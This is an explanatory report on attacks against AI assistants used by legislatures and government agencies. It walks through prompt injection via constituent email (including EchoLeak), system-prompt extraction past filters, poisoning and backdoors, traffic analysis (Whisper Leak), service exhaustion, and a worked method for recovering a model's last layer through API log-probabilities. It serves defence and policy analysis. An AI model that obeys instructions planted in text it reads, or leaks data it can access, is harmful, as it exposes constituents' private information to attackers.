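# Attacks on AI assistants in government offices: model extraction, data leaks and supply-chain compromise

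## What a government assistant is and what it can read

A government assistant is a language-model tool that staff of a legislature or public agency use for official work. A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Most government assistants are commercial products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, or lightly adapted versions of them. Congressional staff in the United States use them to write speeches, sort constituent mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Washington Post, August 2026).

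People also go to a representative's office when a federal agency has lost their paperwork or turned down their claim. A staff member called a caseworker takes up the problem, using constituent information, the personal details that members of the public give the office in letters, forms and requests for help. An assistant that summarises those letters reads these details too. An attacker might use any point where the assistant takes in or puts out text, and together these points make up its attack surface.

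### One request, step by step

Suppose a caseworker asks for a summary of everything a constituent has written about a delayed veterans' benefit, and suppose the office uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that can search a user's mail and files. (House guidance tells staff to keep constituent information out of chatbots, so a House caseworker who did this might well be breaking the rules. The mechanism is the same wherever an office or agency permits it.)

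The request goes to an orchestrator before it reaches the model. The orchestrator is a program that gathers material and passes it between the parts of the system. It starts from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. These instructions cover things like tone, format and forbidden subjects, and the caseworker normally doesn't see them.

The assistant then searches mail, files or the web and adds the results to the model's input, a step called retrieval, or grounding in Microsoft's terms. According to Microsoft, Copilot goes through Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's emails, chats and documents, and can open only what the signed-in user has permission to open. The assistant can therefore read all of a shared casework inbox when the user is a caseworker with rights to it, but not when the user is an intern without those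 rights.

If the administrators have switched on web search, the assistant may also send a query to Bing, which is outside the protected service and handles data under different terms. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, which covers the more limited Copilot Chat, describes these queries as a few words derived from the prompt, sometimes with terms from an uploaded file, and without anything identifying the user or the organisation. Removing the identifiers reduces the risk, but a query that combined a rare illness with the name of a small town could still point to somebody.

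The system prompt, the caseworker's request and the retrieved letters are now in the context window, the text a model processes when it answers. The model receives them as one continuous run of text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that language models do not keep instructions separate from other data. The article summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that advises US state and local governments. A sentence in a constituent's letter reaches the model in the same way as an operator's instruction, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its author had no right to instruct it.

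The model writes the summary and the orchestrator runs safety checks on it. Before a Copilot Chat user sees an answer, the system stores the prompt and response in Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, so that auditors and lawyers can find them later. For the Copilot that searches mail, Microsoft stores the prompt, the response and citations to the material behind the response. A log therefore now holds a condensed copy of the constituent's story, which was previously only in the mailbox.

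### Where the data sits, and who runs each part

Information that passes through an assistant can end up in the model's parameters, the context window or stored logs, and it behaves differently in each.

A model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine what the model writes. They do not change while people use the assistant. Microsoft says it does not train the underlying models on Copilot prompts and responses, so if it keeps to that policy, the caseworker's request does not change the parameters. Constituent information gets into them only if someone trains on it. An office would most likely do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as the office's past letters. One Democratic staffer told The Washington Post that his office was exploring how to feed a lawmaker's past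 statements to an AI tool so that it could write in the lawmaker's voice. Staff can either paste the examples into the context window each time or fine-tune a model on them. Both methods are harmless with public statements. Fine-tuning on private replies to constituents is riskier, because the model's output can reveal traces of those letters to anyone able to query it, and nobody can delete a single letter from the parameters the way they would delete an email.

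The system assembles the context window for each request and discards it afterwards, although in a long chat it normally sends the earlier turns again with each new question. While the assistant is answering, the context window contains the most sensitive text, which is whole letters with names and case numbers.

The organisation keeps logs for as long as its retention policy specifies. Users can reopen old conversations and delete them from their history, and administrators can search the stored record. A year of a caseworker's logs would contain summaries of many clients' personal problems. Files that a user uploads to Copilot Chat stay in that user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, so the organisation has another copy to track.

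Up to four parties run the system. The office, with its chamber's or agency's technical staff, controls accounts and permissions. A software vendor runs the orchestrator, the retrieval and the logs. A model developer trains the model, and a cloud host owns the machines. One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI is both vendor and developer for ChatGPT. Microsoft is vendor and host for Copilot, but the model may come from another company. Microsoft now offers Anthropic's models inside its products with Anthropic as a subprocessor, which means Anthropic handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract terms. Previously, a customer's administrators had to opt in under Anthropic's own terms. An office can find out which companies might process its requests by checking Microsoft's published list of subprocessors, and it can subscribe to changes.

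The House is also preparing to build its own tools. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), covering January to June, describes a cloud platform on which the House can prototype with Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers. It also describes a planned "sandbox" where offices can experiment with advanced uses. In such projects, the House would take on much of the software vendor's role.

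### Chatbots, connected assistants and agents

Products with nearly the same name can differ greatly in what data they can read. Copilot Chat, as the Senate uses it, is a plain chatbot. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces a memo in which the Senate's Chief Information Officer told staff that Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless a user shares it in a prompt, and that it does not search drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, a user of Microsoft's Edge browser can let Copilot Chat read whatever page is open, including an internal one, and can use add-on "agents" that draw on the organisation's shared files.

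A plain chatbot can still hold very sensitive text, because people enter it. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat on interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from inspections of healthcare facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*).

A connected assistant fetches material itself through connectors, which are pieces of software that let it read or act on another system, such as a mailbox. The Copilot that the House bought is of this type. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) described it as a chatbot that staff can sync to their email and OneDrive files. However, House offices keep much of their casework in separate constituent management systems, and nothing in Microsoft's account of Copilot suggests that it can search such a system unless someone builds a connector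 to it.

A chatbot user chooses what goes into the context window, whereas a connected assistant selects material by searching a mailbox that anyone can email. In the first half of 2026, the House's mail gateway recorded about 182 million inbound messages and 51 million blocked ones. The Chief Administrative Officer's staff also removed 86,754 malicious messages after delivery. Until they were removed, an assistant with access to those mailboxes could in principle have retrieved them.

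An agent can also carry out a series of steps, such as sending a message, changing a record or running a program, with little or no human approval in between. In spring 2026 Keeping Pace, the newsletter of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, reported that no parliamentary institution, including the House and Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices still had chatbots but no authorisation for more advanced tools in late September. In the House, Representative Stephanie Bice, who chairs the modernization subcommittee, asked in July for money to build My Intelligent Assistant, or Mia. *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (Committee on House Administration, 2026) describes Mia as a customisable agent connected to data sources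 throughout the House. The request still needed the Appropriations Committee's approval.

The word "agent" is a poor guide to what a product can do. In February 2026 the House's technical staff deployed what the Chief Administrative Officer calls an AI-powered agent on the IT help desk, but going by the description, it advises the people who resolve the tickets. Microsoft's "agents" for Copilot Chat may only answer questions from a set of files. Staff have been setting up more capable tools privately. One Republican aide told The Washington Post about exporting years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account, which now maintains a database of every reporter the aide has dealt with and updates it after each new conversation. The exposure of any of these tools depends on what it can read and what it can change.

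### How widely governments use them

Technical staff in the House began testing Copilot in June 2025. That September, Speaker Mike Johnson announced a wider rollout, in which up to 6,000 licences would be available for a year to a limited number of staff in each office. By December, 150 Member offices, roughly a third of the total, had licences, and the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation expected to open them to every office in January. In August 2026 The Washington Post found about half of the 6,000 licences in use, and House officials had extended the deal. The connected version therefore has perhaps 3,000 users in the House. The plain chatbot has spread further, because the Chief Administrative Officer released a "secure AI chatbot", which the office's report does not name, to all House staff in June 2026.

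Congressional staff can choose among several assistants. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot as approved in the House in June 2026, and all but Claude as approved in the Senate. Each Senate employee can have one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise, as well as Copilot Chat. These were the Senate's first approvals for official data, according to FedScoop, which reported that the Senate had set up separate tiers for non-sensitive and official data in October 2025.

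House spending records give a different picture from licence counts. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reported that ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of the AI spending visible in those records. The records don't show total use because they omit free tools and accounts that staff pay for themselves.

The usual figure for the American states comes from a 2025 survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, which Help Net Security cites. Of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. This is the share of governments where employees use these tools, not the share of employees who use them, so a government with a few dozen users would count the same as one where everybody had a licence.

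The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal for generative AI tools. It had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to a Pentagon official cited in late September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

AI assistants are also spreading through Australia's civilian agencies. The agencies publish statements on their use of AI, and many of these are summarised by the APS AI Tracker, a site that appears to be independent and uses a language model to help follow changes in them. The Department of Social Services lists four tools, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*: a government platform called GovAI Multi-Model, two forms of Copilot, and the transcription service Otter AI. The department's stated uses exclude direct dealings with the public, and a person is supposed to check every output. APS AI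 Tracker's *Department of Education* records that the Department of Education has made Copilot Chat available to all its staff. This appeared in an April 2026 rewrite of the department's statement, which also removed its examples of use, one of which was sorting correspondence.

### What constituents hand over, and who might want it

Federal privacy law generally prevents an agency from discussing a person's file with a congressional office until that person consents in writing. Constituents give that consent on a privacy release form, and they submitted more than 135,000 digital forms to the House in the first half of 2026. The form has fields for inquiries to the tax service and a section for the immigration service. In the same period, the House's web team added further redactions to protect what people enter. The file then grows to include other personal information, such as medical records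 for a disability claim, details of relatives abroad for a visa case, or bank details and an account of how a household is managing without a missing benefit payment. Seventeen offices also use a digital intake form for whistleblowers, who may be in danger if it is revealed that they wrote at all.

Political opinions arrive in far greater volume. The House's platform for email campaigns handled more than 20 million messages in those six months. Many were presumably near-identical, but each tied a person to a position. Combined with the sender's casework file, such a message shows what that person believes as well as what they need from the government. Software is also beginning to process casework in bulk. 18 Member offices are piloting CaseCompass, a tool for spotting national trends in casework that includes automatic tagging by AI.

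Foreign intelligence services have the most obvious use for this material. An immigration file can identify an exile's family back home, a veteran's file can reveal where someone served, and the office's own drafts show what a legislator is about to do. Criminals would want identity numbers and bank details. They could also use details of the case itself, since a fraudster who knows the date of someone's last letter to the tax service sounds convincing on the phone. A political opponent might want an embarrassing draft or a list of who wrote in about abortion or guns.

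Insiders can also misuse an assistant, perhaps only out of curiosity about a neighbour or a former spouse. Copilot's permission rule does not stop them from reading what their accounts can already open. A connected assistant makes this easier, because one question can replace an afternoon of searching through folders that nobody remembered to restrict. The House is extending file sharing between offices through Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, but the sensitivity labels that would mark and protect confidential documents had not reached production testing by mid-2026.

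Researchers at the Center for Internet Security argue that generative AI tools are appealing targets because they have privileged access to systems and data. That is a plausible motive, but it does not establish which of these groups has gone after a government assistant, as opposed to government email in general. The groups also start with different access. An insider already has a login, a well-funded intelligence service can try to get in through one of the office's suppliers, and a stranger without a login or those resources can still send the office an email.

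## Which attacks are specific to AI

An AI-specific attack works because of how a model learns or reads text, and would fail against ordinary software in the same place. For example, a stranger who emails a legislator's office might try to fool the AI assistant that summarises the message. Trying to fool the caseworker who reads it would be ordinary fraud. Good passwords, software updates and tight permissions stop most ordinary attacks but may not stop AI-specific ones.

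*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. This taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as AI 100-2, covers attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems and leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional security taxonomies.

### Four hard cases

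Someone who steals a caseworker's chatbot password can read every saved conversation. A stolen password would also open an email account or a payroll system, so the attack is not specific to AI, however serious the loss. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would stop most attacks of this kind.

Suppose a staff member pastes a spreadsheet of benefit claimants into a public chatbot, much as a contractor did in New South Wales in 2025. This is an ordinary leak, because there is no attacker and uploading the spreadsheet to a free online file converter would have disclosed the same names. But if the provider trained a model on the spreadsheet and a stranger later got the model to reproduce some of the rows, the stranger would be exploiting a weakness specific to AI. One incident can therefore contain both kinds of failure, so the definition works better when applied to single steps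 than to whole incidents.

Using an email to steer an assistant is an AI-specific attack. A mail program only displays the text, but an assistant may treat a sentence in it as an instruction and search the mailbox, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ordinary software has had a similar weakness in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program runs it. Vassilev and colleagues make this comparison and trace both problems to software that takes data and instructions through the same channel. Programmers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that the context window has no equivalent way to separate them.

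A malicious file packaged as a model may be an ordinary attack or one specific to AI. If it contains a program that runs when someone loads the file, it is ordinary malware, and the attacker could have disguised it as a screensaver with the same result. If the harm is in the parameters, the file contains a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a chosen trigger is present. A virus scanner would probably miss a backdoor because the file contains no malicious program. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates the two because they leave different evidence and need different remedies, even if the resulting loss of data looks identical. Matsuoka also notes that a company hosting a model can keep the prompts it receives without using a backdoor. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot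 send anything out, whatever its parameters encode.

### The main attacks

Attackers have eight main ways of getting at a government assistant or the model behind it.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Loss | Direct harm to a constituent? | AI-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model extraction**: using a model's answers to copy its abilities, parameters or hidden instructions | Access to the model, usually for a large number of questions | The developer's investment, or the operator's private instructions | Rarely | Yes |
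| **Training-data extraction**: getting a model to reproduce training text that it has memorised, meaning stored nearly word for word | Access to a model whose training text included something private | Passages of that text | Yes, if it came from constituents' letters | Yes |
| **Membership inference**: judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | Access to the model, and the record or a good guess at it | The fact that the record was there | Yes, if that fact is revealing, as with a model trained on whistleblowers' letters | Yes |
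| **Prompt injection**: planting instructions in text that the assistant reads | A way to put text in front of the assistant, such as the office's email address | Anything the assistant can read or change | Yes | Yes |
| **Poisoning**: planting false or malicious examples in the material a model learns from | Influence over training or fine-tuning data | Reliable answers and, with a backdoor, possibly data | Sometimes, for example through wrong advice about a claim | Yes |
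| **Compromised components**: tampering with a model, plugin or service before it reaches the office | A foothold at a supplier | Anything the component can reach | Yes, if it can reach casework | Only if the tampering changes what the model has learned or reads |
| **Exhaustion of a service**: giving an assistant so much work that it slows down, stops or runs up a large bill | An account, a stolen access key or a public chat window | Money and working time | Only through delay | Partly |
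| **Traffic analysis**: inferring what a conversation is about from the size and timing of encrypted messages | A position on the network between the user and the provider | The topic, and sometimes part of the wording | Possibly, but the topic alone rarely identifies anyone | Partly |

Exhaustion and traffic analysis are borderline cases because both are older than language models. Attackers have flooded servers for decades, and eavesdroppers could already use patterns in encrypted traffic to guess which website someone was visiting. Language models make both attacks easier because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the amount of computation depends heavily on the request.

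### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE sort them

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. The current edition, from March 2025, lists three goals for attacks on AI systems: interrupting a system (availability), making it misbehave (integrity) and getting private information out of it (privacy). For generative AI it adds a fourth, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions set by the system's owner. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading. Prompt injection can serve any of the four goals and is listed under each.

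The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is a nonprofit that writes guidance for software developers. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) revised in August, ranks the risks that a developer ought to deal with, whether or not there is an attacker. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
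3. Excessive agency (an assistant with more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt and other text that users don't normally see)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index that retrieval searches)
10. Improper output handling (other programs trusting the model's output without checking it)

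OWASP dropped its separate entry for model theft in the 2025 edition and now covers model cloning under unbounded consumption, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. This grouping makes sense for a developer, who can reduce both copying and runaway bills by limiting how much each user can query the model, though it is odd from the victim's point of view.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, argue that traditional security models remain essential but miss some of the attack paths that AI opens up. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques for achieving them. The catalogue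 is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) recorded 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for that November. EC-Council, a training company, later counted 170 techniques, though that may include sub-techniques. Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique, using "feasible" for those that have worked in a research setting.

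These differences affect which events are counted as AI security incidents. The pasted spreadsheet can fall under OWASP's second entry, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* says that entry typically involves data that users enter by accident and other people later see. NIST's taxonomy covers it only if someone attacks. OWASP also lists stolen credentials as one route to unbounded consumption, while NIST leaves password theft to conventional security. A chatbot that gives wrong answers with no attacker involved is seventh on OWASP's list but outside NIST's scope.

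Researchers also disagree about what the term "model extraction" covers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, include training-data extraction and prompt theft. They reason that a model learns from its training text, so recovering that text extracts something from the model. The same team's *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, also from 2025, defines model extraction more narrowly, as an attack that aims to replicate a model's functionality.

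The first survey's formulas give good reason to treat model extraction and training-data extraction as separate attacks. To copy a model $M$, the attacker collects questions $x$ with their answers $M(x)$ and trains a new model $M'$ to minimize the total discrepancy $\sum L(M'(x), M(x))$. This harms the developer. In training-data extraction, the attacker obtains training documents $d$ for which some prompt $p$ produces a close match, $\mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold for a match. The people harmed are those who wrote the documents or appear in them. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same distinction, between attacks on "model privacy" and attacks on "data privacy".

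### What encrypted traffic gives away

Chatbots usually send their answers one token or a few tokens at a time, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so an eavesdropper can see the size of each piece and the time between pieces. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

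*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one chosen topic, even where a provider sends tokens in groups. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then recorded the encrypted traffic and trained three types of classifier to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of the training data to test the classifiers on new wordings.

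The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models on the researchers' accuracy measure, where guessing would score about 50%. (The paper's text gives the number of models as 17, but its results table shows 12.) The classifier scored between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models and lower for Amazon's Nova models.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for something much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a case with one money-laundering conversation for every 10,000 others. They projected that for 17 models, the classifier would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), treats this as a practical threat from an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi.

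The claim of no false alarms is weaker than it sounds. The researchers appear to have tested for false alarms on about 2,300 unrelated questions, judging by their results. Finding none in 2,300 is compatible with a true rate of a dozen per 10,000, and a single false alarm in the test would have reduced the share of correct alarms from 100% to about 4%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend a conservative reading. The result for GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, probably the study's closest match to what a Copilot user had at the time, was also much less worrying. About 99 of every 100 alarms would have been false, although the classifiers did better against that model with more training data.

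The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft also adopted, adds a random amount of filler text to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on GPT-4o mini, the filler lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but small errors matter a great deal when the target is one conversation in 10,000. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model, and an eavesdropper using it to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have found that about 98 of every 100 flagged conversations were false alarms. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, which seems fair for this particular attack.

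Newer work has not tested those fixes. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models running on their own server. They could identify the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, out of six, with 76.7%. An eavesdropper would learn very little about a constituent from types such as "summarisation" and "code generation". The experiment also gave the eavesdropper a complete list of the possible answers, which a real one would not have.

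The risk is therefore probably small for an office that uses a large provider with a fix in place. It is greater for a staff member who travels abroad and uses another provider's chatbot over a hotel network. Using a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption, or turning off streaming would help.

### Exhausting a service

"Unbounded consumption", OWASP's term for exhaustion, rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 list. Slowing down an ordinary website usually takes a lot of traffic. With a language model, one small request may cause a lot of work, because the model can reason at length, call other tools and retry failed steps. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, also quoted by ReversingLabs, says that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. Cohen distinguishes denial of service, where other people can't use the system, from "denial of wallet", where the owner is billed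 for the work. Ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem. For example, a tiny compressed file can expand until it fills a disk.

A House office with a fixed number of Copilot licences is unlikely to see such a bill. The House's planned prototypes on Amazon's Bedrock are more exposed if the House pays by usage. Any agency with a public chatbot is also more exposed, because anyone can write to it. Constituents would face delays, which can be serious for someone asking about an overdue payment. Limiting the number of requests is not enough because their costs vary so much, so OWASP also recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents.

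### The sceptic's case

A sceptic would say that constituents mostly lose their privacy through stolen passwords, careless uploads and badly set permissions, and that AI-specific attacks are a distraction. OWASP's incident data fit this view better than its risk ranking does. For the 2026 edition of the ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and could classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of each risk's score, and the incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection ranked first overall, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, ranked near the top on incidents. Excessive agency, which is largely a problem of permissions, ranked high on both measures.

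OWASP says few clean cases of prompt injection reach a public database because security teams fight it so hard. That may be true, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare. Several of OWASP's sponsors sell AI security products, which is a reason for some caution about the vote, though hardly proof of bias. However, prompt injection is easy to miss. An assistant steered by an attacker searches the mailbox with the user's own permissions, so its log can look like normal work, and an office that notices only the missing data will report a data leak rather than prompt injection.

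The sceptic is probably right about harm that has already happened. The incident record is a poorer guide to connected assistants in legislatures, because it covers organisations of every kind and few legislative staff had such an assistant until recently.

Records of failed attacks would help to show whether the low count is due to good defences or to the attack being rare. The logs of mail gateways and AI vendors should contain many blocked injection attempts in the first case and very few in the second. A useful figure would be the number of messages blocked by the House's mail gateway that contain instructions for an assistant.

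Investigations of confirmed leaks would be better evidence still. Each leak that a second login step or a corrected permission would have prevented supports the sceptic. Evidence against the sceptic would be a leak of constituent information that happened despite secure accounts, correct permissions and up-to-date software, because a model followed instructions in a stranger's text or repeated its training data. Matsuoka's grading of evidence suits this question because it separates laboratory demonstrations, weaknesses in real products and confirmed incidents. On that scale, Whisper Leak is a weakness in real products, with no known victim.

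## Copying a model through its answers

Attackers can use model extraction to try to copy a model's abilities, its parameters or its system prompt. They mostly copy abilities by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. This requires a great many answers, collected through one account or thousands, and produces a new model that can do some of the same work. Recovering parameters requires numerical scores that a chat window doesn't display, and the best-known attack recovered a single layer of a model. Anyone who can chat with an assistant can try to recover its system prompt, a piece of text that may contain private information.

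Copying a model through its answers most obviously harms the company that made it. A government office that rents the model has much less to lose, except in a few cases that depend on how it set up its assistant and how its staff access the model.

### Recovering parameters

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered parameters from OpenAI's commercial models by sending requests through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they describe this as the first time anyone had extracted precise information from a deployed model of this kind.

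A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. The last step of the calculation is a multiplication:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and $z$ is the list of $v$ scores, one for each token. The model's last layer, $W$, is a grid of parameters with $v$ rows and $d$ columns. The model's width, $d$, is far smaller than $v$. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

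Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same $d$ columns. If an attacker sends many prompts and puts the resulting lists side by side in a grid, the grid's rank is at most $d$. The rank is the largest number of lists that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Once the attacker has $d$ such lists, any further list will be a mixture of them.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two:

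$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that three prompts give the hidden lists $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,5)$. The attacker sees only the scores, which are $(1,2,3,0)$, $(3,1,4,5)$ and $(5,5,10,5)$. The third score list equals the second plus twice the first. Every later score list will also be a sum of multiples of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two.

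The first two lists also contain the last layer in a scrambled form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows the left-hand side but cannot separate $W$ from the small matrix $G$ beside it. More prompts would not help, because a model with $WG$ as its last layer and $G^{-1}h$ as its hidden list would produce exactly the same scores. Mathematicians call this recovering $W$ "up to a linear change".

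Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every list look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a toy model of width 64, the values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. The method gave the right width, or was off by one, for five of the six public models Carlini and colleagues tried. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

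No commercial service known to the team gave out complete lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and developers could add a bias to make chosen tokens likelier. Converting scores to log-probabilities shifts all of them by the same amount, so the differences between tokens survive. An attacker could use the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and then correct for the bias. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, this takes roughly 13 million requests. Requests were cheap, as these costs from Carlini and colleagues show:

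| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission in advance. It confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The costs marked as estimates are for layers the team chose not to extract.

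The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, it would have about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath. Khilar argues that much of the layers beneath cannot be recovered even in principle, because different parameters can produce identical answers. In one toy network, 87.5% of the parameters in a lower grid could change without affecting any output. The figure would be different for a real model, because the toy network's inputs were designed to vary in only 8 of 64 directions.

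OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them. The paper suggests restrictions such as removing the bias setting or refusing requests that use both the bias and log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when a request can't combine them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted log-probabilities because of the extraction risk. An agency that hosts its own fine-tuned model can leave log-probabilities switched off.

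### Recovering the system prompt

The system prompt is in the context window, so a model can repeat it. The operator can tell the model to keep it secret, but the model may not follow that instruction, and a filter that blocks the exact wording may miss a paraphrase or a translation. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between getting an assistant to disclose its prompt and reconstructing the prompt from the assistant's behaviour. A reconstruction succeeds if it makes a model answer in much the same way as the original prompt does, even if the wording differs. Their survey also cites Hui and colleagues, who found that commercial applications frequently leaked their prompts because they filtered their outputs inconsistently.

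A leaked prompt may be a serious commercial loss for a software company that sells it. A legislator's office would mostly lose some instructions about tone and letter format. The loss would be worse if the prompt contained a password or a list of constituents whose letters need special handling. An agency with a public chatbot might have included its rules for catching fraud, such as the size of claim that triggers a manual check, and a dishonest claimant could then keep claims just below that size.

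The remedy is to write the system prompt as though it will be published, which takes little effort compared with most remedies in computer security. Passwords belong in the software around the model, which can use them without placing them in the context window.

### The distillation campaigns

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Answers that include their reasoning are the most valuable for this, because the new model can learn how to break a problem down as well as what to conclude. Academics have also openly distilled companies' models. *DistillGuard* (2026) lists Stanford's Alpaca among several projects that trained small models on the outputs of commercial ones.

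The current dispute is about companies that distill other companies' models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It said the developers had used proxy services, which resell access and spread requests over many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

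Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, which a large software company could plausibly reach in ordinary testing. The case against DeepSeek therefore depended more on the content of its prompts, some of which asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

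In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers. The counts below cover different periods, so they are not a ranking.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
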